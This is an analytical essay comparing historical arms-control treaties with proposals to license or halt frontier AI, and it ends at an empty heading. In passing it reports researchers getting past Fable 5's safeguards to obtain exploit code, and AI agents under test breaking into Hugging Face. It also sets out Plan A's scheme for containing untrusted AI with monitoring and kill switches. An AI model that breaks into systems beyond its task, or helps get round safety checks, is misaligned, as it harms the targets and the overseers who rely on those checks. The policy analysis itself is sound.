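A heavy cruiser was much less powerful than a battleship, and Hall thinks heavy cruisers were of little use in the Second World War. Aircraft carriers proved far more dangerous. The Washington treaty capped their total tonnage too, at 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, but it allowed each country to convert two existing capital ships into carriers. The U.S. Navy notes that this may have unintentionally encouraged conversions. While new battleships were banned, carriers were also the only warships above 10,000 tons that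 designers could still work on. Of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, one had begun as a battleship and another as a battlecruiser.

Most admirals in 1922 still considered the battleship more important, so the negotiators could hardly have foreseen this. People drafting an AI agreement might be just as wrong about which permitted research matters most.

The treaties may have slowed naval technology as a whole. Hall finds that a capital ship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, which was unusual even for peacetime. Small budgets probably caused some of the slowdown. But an AI agreement that slowed progress as much would achieve a lot, even with a few loopholes.

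### Building up to the limit

According to Kansas State University, before the Washington conference the US Navy's General Board, a committee of senior admirals, wanted the United States and Britain to keep building until each had a million tons of capital ships, and Japan until it had 600,000. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead proposed keeping about 500,000 tons for the United States, 600,000 for Britain and 300,000 for Japan, and scrapping the rest. Both plans gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage, but the board's ceiling would have led navies to build more ships, while Hughes's led them to break ships up.

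The London limits were closer to the board's idea, because they allowed Britain and the United States more cruisers and other small warships than they already had. At first neither country built up to them. Both wanted to save money and hoped the next conference would lower the limits. Japan did build up to its limits, and for some years had more cruisers than the United States. Once relations worsened in the mid-1930s, President Roosevelt set out to build up to the American limits as well.

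A generous licence could have the same effect as a high cap. Suppose the largest model so far took 10^26 FLOP to train, and regulators license five companies to use up to 10^27. Each company knows its rivals may use that much and will probably assume they will, so it has a reason to use the full 10^27 FLOP on its next model even if it had planned to use less. A limit below the compute used for existing models, such as the 10^24 FLOP in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, gives companies no higher level to build up to.

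Plan A falls between these cases. Its shared ceiling would keep rising, and each increase would give companies a new target. But the first company to reach it would gain only a temporary lead, because it would then have to wait for the next increase. Small increases would limit how far ahead anyone could get, but a tenfold increase could start a short race.

### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, in a deal known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. They promised not to build new silos for long-range land-based missiles and capped the number of launch tubes on their submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the deal did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

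The United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines, and had not added any since 1967. The Soviet land-based force grew from about 1,000 to 1,500 during the talks, according to Russian Life (2007). But American engineers had learned to put several warheads, usually called MIRVs, on one missile and aim each at a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, projected that MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, from about 1,100 to 2,100. The total would reach 2,100 without any extra missiles if 550 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles carried three warheads each and the other 450 carried one.

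The launcher freeze can't have pushed the United States into multiple warheads (MIRVs), although it looks like a clear case of displacement, because the American tests came before the freeze. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States ran those tests between autumn 1968 and late 1969, while the talks were delayed, and was five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The briefing notes also say that it had no plans for more land-based launchers, so the freeze didn't make it give up anything.

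The freeze probably did affect the Soviet Union, which had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. At that rate it would have built about 1,000 more during the agreement's five-year term. Once it couldn't build more silos, putting more warheads on each missile became more attractive, and it began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. So the competition shifted from launchers toward warheads.

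The substitute, MIRVs, was more dangerous in one respect, because in a crisis it could give both governments a stronger reason to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker could use its whole force and destroy only about half of the other side's missiles. With three per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left.

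American planners also wanted MIRVs to overwhelm missile defences. A second treaty, signed on the same day as the launcher freeze, strictly limited those defences, but MIRV deployment continued. Similarly, an AI company might keep a capability it developed to beat a rival even after an agreement restrained that rival.

Governments took 19 years after SALT I to close the gap. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never approved it. The two countries did not limit total warheads until the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 under its counting rules. Finke considers START perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit frontier AI, though its last successor has now expired.

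### Nuclear tests above and below ground

Early nuclear tests took place mostly in the open air and spread radioactive fallout over large areas. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground. France and China did not join. In 1974 the two superpowers also agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives these totals since 1945:

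| State | Tests in the atmosphere | Tests underground |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 |
| France | 50 | 160 |
| China | 23 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 528 | 1,528 |

The ban changed where its members tested more than how often. By the association's yearly figures, the three countries carried out 537 tests in the ten years up to 1963 and 566 in the next ten. But the earlier decade included an informal pause from November 1958 to September 1961. In the eight years of that decade when they did test, they averaged 67 tests a year, compared with 57 a year after the treaty, so their testing fell slightly at most.

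Underground testing was much safer for everyone else. According to the United Nations, an underground explosion produces negligible fallout if the ground contains it completely, although some tests leaked. Underground tests were also smaller. The totals in the Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* imply that China's atmospheric tests averaged about 950 kilotons and its underground tests about 70, while France's averaged about 200 and 25.

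But the arms race continued after the test ban, and governments used most tests to develop weapons or study their effects. If AI developers switched from a banned training method to a safer one, people near the work might be better off, but the systems would become just as powerful. The test ban is therefore an encouraging precedent for switching methods only if the banned method is the main danger, and supporters of an AI ban mostly worry about what the finished system could do.

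The informal pause suggests that a temporary ban may lead to a surge when it ends. The world's nuclear powers carried out 55 tests in 1957 and 116 in 1958, most of them before the pause began. When it ended, the Soviet Union exploded 59 devices in the last four months of 1961, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, the most in any year. The 368 tests from 1958 to 1962 averaged about 74 a year, more than in 1957, even though hardly anyone tested for nearly three of those years. Testing had been increasing quickly before the pause and might have reached similar levels without it. Still, the surge resembles the burst of development that Finke fears from an agreement with a known end date.

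The effect of the 150-kiloton limit is harder to judge. The superpowers began observing it in 1976 and conducted 408 tests over the next ten years, compared with 563 in the ten years from 1964. The treaty limited the size of explosions, not their number, so it probably explains little of the fall. It made testing the largest warheads harder but still allowed a lot of useful work on smaller ones.

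In 1996 governments tried to close this gap with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. It still isn't legally in force, because nine countries that must ratify it haven't. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since then, ten times in total. The superpowers had already stopped by 1992, as the Cold War ended, so the treaty seems to have preserved a halt that started for other reasons.

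### Blinding and dazzling lasers

In October 1995, delegates in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Doswald-Beck explains in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that they could act fairly quickly because the members of an existing convention on conventional weapons had left room to add rules for new ones. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using these weapons or transferring them to anyone else. It does not prohibit making them, and it does not cover accidental blinding by lasers with other military purposes.

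Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the US Army was about to decide whether to produce a laser that could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away. The Pentagon cancelled it the same month delegates adopted the ban. Blinding lasers may not have been entirely new to war, since Iraqi lasers reportedly injured the eyes of thousands of Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, but no major army had come to depend on them.

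The protocol against blinding lasers still let armies use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, measure distances or guide bombs. Soldiers have since used dazzling lasers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. This is less harmful than blinding the drivers and may sometimes replace shooting at them, though a strong dazzling laser can injure someone who is too close. The governments that negotiated the protocol never meant to ban dazzling lasers, and no later rule has banned them.

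There are no official figures for how many lasers of each sort armies have, because the protocol doesn't require countries to report them or accept inspections. There also wasn't much of a race for the ban to redirect. The case shows that governments can ban a usable weapon and accept a milder substitute, but not what they would do about a weapon they thought their survival depended on.

The ban also depends on what a laser is for. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) quotes Human Rights Watch's view that laser weapons differ from rangefinders and target designators in "function, mission or intent". A government might accept that distinction for a small battlefield device but not for an AI training run, because the resulting model could later serve almost any purpose.

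### Governments ban what they want least

In these four cases, bans look better than ceilings. Governments replaced atmospheric tests with tests that produced much less fallout, and blinding lasers with dazzling ones. The limit on launchers did nothing to stop countries from putting more warheads on their missiles. But governments tend to ban things they can do without, so these cases are weak evidence that an AI ban would also work better than a ceiling.

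Governments often accepted limits that required them to give up little. Hall reports that British naval spending fell from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million in 1920–21, before the Washington conference met. Admirals who expected their budgets to shrink anyway preferred to make the cuts together with their rivals. In 1972 the United States agreed to freeze its number of missile launchers when it had no plans to build more. The nuclear powers that joined the 1963 test ban already knew how to test underground, which the treaty still allowed.

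It is easy to give a treaty too much credit for cuts that a government had already planned. Suppose a navy has 30 battleships and already plans to cut them to 20. A treaty then limits it to 18. The navy cuts 12 battleships, but the treaty caused only two of those cuts. None of the four cases has a reliable estimate of what governments would have done without an agreement.

The same bias makes displacement look worse than it was. Negotiators left out cruisers in 1922 because Britain and France wanted them, and left out multiple warheads in 1972, when the United States had a large lead in them. Governments would have built many of these weapons without any treaty, so their later growth partly reflects how much governments wanted them rather than competition that a ban had pushed elsewhere.

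Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect limited agreements. In his model, two states can cooperate by reducing their military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows. Roughly, neither can have so few weapons that the other would gain by attacking. If a small secret project could produce a decisive AI advantage, this constraint might be very tight. Fearon also argues, in the earlier *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. A permanent AI treaty could therefore be harder to conclude than a short one, even if both sides would keep it.

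Governments today see frontier AI as more like cruisers in 1922 or multiple warheads in 1972 than like blinding lasers. It is useful in many ways, and the leading states don't want to fall behind. That makes a prohibition less likely than these successful bans suggest. It also makes a strict licensing agreement less likely, because each government would try to set the ceiling above what its own companies planned to build, as the Americans did with launchers. Either agreement would be easier to reach if leaders came to believe they could do without superintelligence.

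## What AI licences and thresholds have done so far

Governments have already begun to restrict frontier AI without a treaty. For part of 2026, the United States decided who could use its companies' best models, and since 2022 it has limited which chips American companies can sell to China. The EU and three American states have attached legal duties to frontier models. Unlike the licences in the proposed agreements, these rules don't require developers to get permission before training a model. They still offer some evidence of how AI companies respond to official approval and numerical limits.

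### The suspension of Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* traces the government's closer interest in new models to that release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order directed agencies to design a classified test for advanced cyber capabilities. The developer of a model that met the threshold could give the government access for up to 30 days, then release the model first to "trusted partners" selected with the government.

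All of this was voluntary. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people involved wanted to make the testing mandatory, but Trump's adviser David Sacks prevented it. The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 went to a few partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

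The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But outsiders can't easily check who was right, because the government did not publish its order or its evidence.

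According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order most likely relied on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often done this to companies selling chip technology to China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. If this reading is right, the United States imposed a licence requirement ten days after Trump signed an executive order disclaiming one. The disclaimer applied only to that executive order and did not affect older export powers.

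On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a statement carried by CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its future models, and staff and computing power to help test them.

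OpenAI faced similar restrictions. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Lutnick phoned to warn against going ahead until more agencies agreed.

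MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls this a "de-facto licensing regime", in which officials decide which models to allow for public use, which to reserve for approved users and which to ban. That seems a fair description of how companies released models in June, but it doesn't describe how they built them, because OpenAI needed no approval to train GPT-5.6 or use it internally.

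The episode gives some support to the channelling argument. Anthropic obeyed within hours and offered the government closer supervision, as a company might if it stood to lose a valuable licence. But it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and had doubled its safeguards team in the month before the launch, so the threat of losing access to the market can't explain all of its care. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time, roughly a month's work for 1,000 chips, to look for ways around Sol's safeguards. That search probably began before the order against Anthropic, which came only two weeks before Sol's release.

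There may also have been political reasons for the order. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. A week after the suspension, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* left open whether officials were worried about national security, disliked Anthropic or both. If dislike was a major reason for the order, the case is poor evidence of how an authority with published rules would behave.

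Companies can't compete to meet a standard they haven't seen. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a law with a transparent process. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials stop a dangerous model immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep Fable 5 offline.

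### Customers moved faster than developers

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, benefited most clearly from the suspension. In June it had launched GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so Washington could not switch it off. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) found that the model ranked above Anthropic's by early July on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, links the suspension to wider doubts about relying on American AI.

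This looks like displacement, since a restriction on American models sent some customers to a Chinese one. However, GLM-5.2 was also new, open and about a sixth of the price of the leading closed American models. Chinese models had made a similar jump in market share without any American suspension. Their share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a study by the research organisation Rand cited by Geo News.

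Gaining customers is also different from racing, and nothing public suggests that Z.ai or any American company trained its next model faster because Fable 5 was offline. Z.ai had already been trying to catch up with American companies for years when its founder told Elon Musk in June that it could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027.

The effect on American politics may have been larger. While the controls were still in force, Sacks praised GLM-5.2 and argued that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". So a licensing scheme that binds one country's companies can create pressure to remove it, even if it doesn't change how quickly foreign rivals work.

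Delaying releases might also hide progress from competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to half the delay, so another 30 days of delay would add about two weeks to the lead. An authority could prevent this by telling rivals roughly how capable the new model was, but the companies would probably object.

### China's controls on its own models

China seems to be moving towards similar restrictions. MacCarthy reports that the government is starting to require companies to keep their most capable models closed and offer them only to approved users. This would be a big change, because Chinese companies usually publish their models for anyone to download. The government already reviews AI systems before release to control political content, and it could extend those reviews to safety.

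The change was far from complete by mid-September, when the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) still described China as trying to spread cheap, open models around the world. A country can't easily do that while reserving its best models for approved users, though it might release slightly weaker ones openly.

The American and Chinese governments both appear to be acting mainly out of fear. American officials suspected that people in China would use American models to attack critical infrastructure, and MacCarthy describes Chinese leaders as having the same worry about the United States. China's security minister has singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as potential threats, and the authorities have told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's. As in the nuclear cases, governments seem to care more about a rival's capability than about the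 prestige of an official top tier.

If China closes its best models, fewer customers could switch to them during another American suspension. The two countries would then have something a little like a common rule on releases, though neither would have agreed to it and both could keep training stronger models privately.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The best evidence of displacement in AI comes from chips. In August 2022, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100. In October the department extended the requirement to any chip that reached two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working with. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging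 data with other chips, which matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly share results.

Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia kept the processing speed and slowed the data exchange to make the A800, which it had ready for China about a month after the rule came out. It then made the H800 from its stronger H100 in the same way.

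| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
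| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No licence needed until April 2025 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1. Its engineers wrote their own software to lose less time to the slow links between chips. The rule probably made their work harder, but it didn't stop them from producing a strong model.

In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on links. Chips scoring 2,400 or more now generally came under some form of control, as did some lower-scoring chips with a lot of processing power for their size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. It had about 15% of the H100's processing power, which made it much worse for training.

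But the revised rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's memory was about 20% faster than the H100's. When a trained model answers a question, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 was therefore quite good at running trained models. A threshold that counts only training compute similarly leaves out the compute used to run a model.

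Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just inside published limits, as navies did with heavy cruisers. But the government reacted much faster than the naval powers had, taking a year to restrict the A800 and H800 and another 18 months to restrict the H20, compared with eight years for cruisers. The 2023 revision also cut by 85% the processing power of the best new chip Nvidia could sell China without a licence. Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers, not to beat a rival AI developer, so its behaviour is better evidence about evasion than about racing.

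Later events look more like pressure to raise the limits. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then promised in July to grant such licences. That December, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200's processing score is almost seven times the H20's. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the United States has allowed some H200 sales under licence.

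Nvidia has favoured some exports to China, and Associated Press notes that Trump consults its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lobbying isn't the only plausible explanation. By then Nvidia had faster chips that China still could not buy, so the United States could sell the H200 and keep a lead. Chinese chips were also improving. Z.ai is on an American trade blacklist, but James (2026) reports in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5* that its GLM-5.2 led the open-weight rankings on Huawei chips. China had been funding its own chip industry since long before 2022, though losing access to Nvidia's best products gave it another reason to hurry.

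### Has anyone trained just below a threshold?

Developers could treat training limits the same way and stop just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's frontier AI law. There appears to be no documented case of this. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, is below the EU threshold, but DeepSeek released it before the EU's duties took effect, and a chip shortage better explains its size.

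That isn't strong evidence that thresholds are harmless, because deliberate avoidance would be hard to detect. Economists detect people limiting their income to avoid a tax by looking for an unusually large number of incomes just below the level where the tax starts. The same method would work badly for AI models, since many developers don't publish their training compute and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model with an estimated 9×10^24 FLOP might have used anything from 4.5×10^24 to 1.8×10^25, so it could fall on either side of the EU threshold.

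Developers also have little reason to stay below these thresholds. A company that crosses the EU threshold has to assess its model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it can carry on training. Staying below 10^25 FLOP would mean using less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, which would probably cost a leading company far more than complying with the rules. A threshold above which training was illegal, like the 10^24 FLOP limit in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, would give developers a much stronger reason to stay just below it.

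ARI's plan would apply only to developers that have trained or started training a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company could avoid the rules by staying below either figure, much as Nvidia avoided the 2022 rule by exceeding only one of its two limits. A regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule.

### The White House Accord

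On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their work, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for overseeing it. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't enforce it in court. It doesn't limit capabilities or how fast the companies may build.

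Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced the week after he met the companies' leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton will lead it, according to Riley (2026), *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*.

Defenders of licensing can cite the accord, in which six competitors accepted outside audits at the same time, but it doesn't really test their argument because a company that fails an audit has no licence to lose. The signatories may have wanted to avoid a stricter law, or preferred audits they could plan for to sudden orders like the one in June. They also had a reason to improve their controls whatever the government did, because in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

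Critics of licensing can reply that the accord supervises the race without slowing it, as Gan's model also predicts. OpenAI kept releasing models, including Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* in late November. But two months is too short a time to judge the accord, and these models may have been well under way when the companies signed it.

OpenAI has also suggested a way to measure how fast the industry is advancing. It published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If every company published it, an authority could see who was speeding up and might eventually set a common limit. The figure would not include improvements from later stages of training, so companies might concentrate on those stages.

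### States outside the leading pair

Other governments have started asking for a say in how companies build frontier AI and for access to the results. In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in India's Tribune, lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. The leaders want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review. They also want the UN to consider a body, loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

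The United States and China did not sign. The Tribune objects that they have built "a private room for themselves" and may set the rules for everyone else. India did not sign either, although it has long argued that AI governance must not make the gap between leading countries and the rest permanent. That argument is close to its old complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The prize argument is right that excluded states will see discrimination. It also predicts that they will try to build their own top-tier systems, but the September call contains no such plan. One explanation is that these states prefer rules to a race. Another is that many lack the chips and researchers to compete, while signing a declaration requires almost nothing of them. Japan, South Korea and Britain are better placed to build frontier AI than most of the signatories, and they stayed out too.

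The June suspension gave American allies a more practical worry, because their companies lost access to Fable 5 overnight. Transformer reported that leaders at that month's G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee access to advanced models. If such a scheme worked, these countries would have less need to build their own models, but if it failed, they might turn to China's. MacCarthy thinks the United States will struggle to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight".

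The United States and China are also recruiting partners. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The American-led Pax Silica group works with Japan, Britain, Australia and others on AI supply chains. A future licensing agreement might therefore have to deal with two blocs, each with its own models, chips and preferred rules.

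### US-China talks up to November 2026

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, and Chinese officials said afterwards that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI. The Associated Press reported that they had made little progress by mid-September. Sacks claimed that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of advanced AI, and that the United States could not verify any promise China made. An account linked to Chinese state media said the United States should first show that safety rules worked on its own companies.

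These positions fit the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which each side might restrain itself if it were sure the other would. But they would also fit a government that only wanted to win. Trump has repeatedly said that whoever leads in AI "wins", and Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Better verification would help in a trust dilemma but would do little if both governments preferred to race.

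When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents and to continue talking in what the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the talks may not be limited to systems far beyond human ability. The governments have not announced which incidents they would have to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

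Trump and Xi met again in China in November, when it hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview reported by VOA that the two leaders agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This commitment is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement from the meeting.

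At the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Soon afterwards, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The two governments have announced no agreement on a ban or a shared system of licences. So far they have cooperated on accidents and human control of weapons, which requires neither side to give up much of its position in the race.

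## Supervised scaling or a full halt in scenarios and expert forecasts

No agreement is in force to study, so the most detailed comparison of allowing and banning the most capable AI comes from forecasters debating what an agreement should contain. They disagree about Plan A and its main rival, Plan S, which both begin with a deal between the United States and China. Companies would then keep building stronger AI slowly under Plan A, or stop for several years under Plan S.

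The two camps agree on quite a lot. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that his team had ranked five options by speed. The fastest, Plan D, is to race without restraint. In Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months but keeps its lead over China. In Plan B, it also tries to slow China down, with measures ranging from strict export controls to military strikes. Only Plans A and S involve a deal with China. Eli Lifland, who helped write Plan A, considers Plan S much better than B, C and D but worse than A.

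### Tracked chips and published research

Plan A starts with chips. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, expects the two governments to control the supply of new ones fairly easily, because so few companies design or make them. The governments would tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use a power station's worth of electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

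The chips would then move to data centres that the other country could inspect. Some of the monitoring equipment still needs one or two years of development. The initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, according to Kokotajlo's figures in Rodriguez and Cox.

Data centres that serve customers would have slow connections between their chips, making them very inefficient for training. Research and training would happen in separate data centres, where inspectors would log everything and publish the logs. Kokotajlo hopes that outside scientists would then notice dangerous training methods that a small regulator might miss. Publication should also weaken the incentive to race, as in Gan's model.

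Under the plan, companies could research algorithms as long as they published them, but the participating governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. Most progress would come from larger training runs. In about five years, AI would reach what the plan calls top-expert level, matching the best human professionals in nearly every field while being faster and cheaper. Development would then pause until researchers were very confident that they could align a superintelligence. In the scenario this takes another five years, but Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely.

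Until then, the plan relies on containing AI that people can't yet fully trust. According to Alexander, network connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the contained AI did and report suspicious behaviour to people.

The permitted tier would be extremely valuable even without reaching superintelligence. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. Governments would limit growth to one doubling a year. A shared ceiling would keep any company from getting far ahead, but companies would still have a lot of money to compete for beneath it, and a country that secretly exceeded it could gain far more.

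The last mechanism, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, is meant to deal with that temptation. New data centres would have kill switches that both governments could use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the other side's army could easily reach them. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose what they had built since signing it and keep roughly the computing power they had before.

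### Lifland's case for continuing to build

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that any deal would last. He puts the risk that a deal dissolves or is badly weakened within five years at roughly 35 to 40%, with a wide margin of error, and thinks the two outcomes contribute about equally. The 50% estimate for failure by 2040, which also seems to come from the Plan A team, would imply that most of the risk comes early. If 62.5% of deals survive the first five years, the midpoint of Lifland's range, and 50% survive ten, then 80% of those that survive the first five years also survive the next five.

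Lifland prefers Plan A if the deal is likely to collapse. If it collapsed after three years, people under Plan A would have had three years of help from improving AI with alignment research and government decisions. Under Plan S, they would have had the same three years but got much less useful work done, because their AI would not have improved.

Assume for now that the deal has the same chance, *f*, of failing under both plans. Suppose Plan A's continued development adds *a* percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if the deal holds, but the research it allows cuts the risk by *b* points if the deal fails. Plan A is then safer if *f* × *b* is greater than (1 − *f*) × *a*. At Lifland's midpoint of 37.5%, *b* has to be more than 1.67 times *a*, so if continued development adds 3 points of risk, the research has to remove more than 5. If the chance of failure is only 10%, the research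 has to remove more than 27.

This matches Lifland's stated view. If the deal were very unlikely to fail, he would think the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. He accepts that a halt is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that Plan A carries a higher risk of catastrophe from misjudging how fast to go.

He also guesses that a halt is more likely to fail than supervised scaling, because better AI would help governments develop technology that stabilises the deal, perhaps better lie detection or monitoring. He isn't confident about this, since better AI could also destabilise the deal. If he is wrong and a halt would last longer, that could make up for the research it gives up.

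Alexander also gives reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements tend to break down within a few decades, and the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss could support a secret project. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university laboratory might eventually have enough equipment to build a dangerous system. And the world would spend longer at risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent.

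### Fuel for a later race

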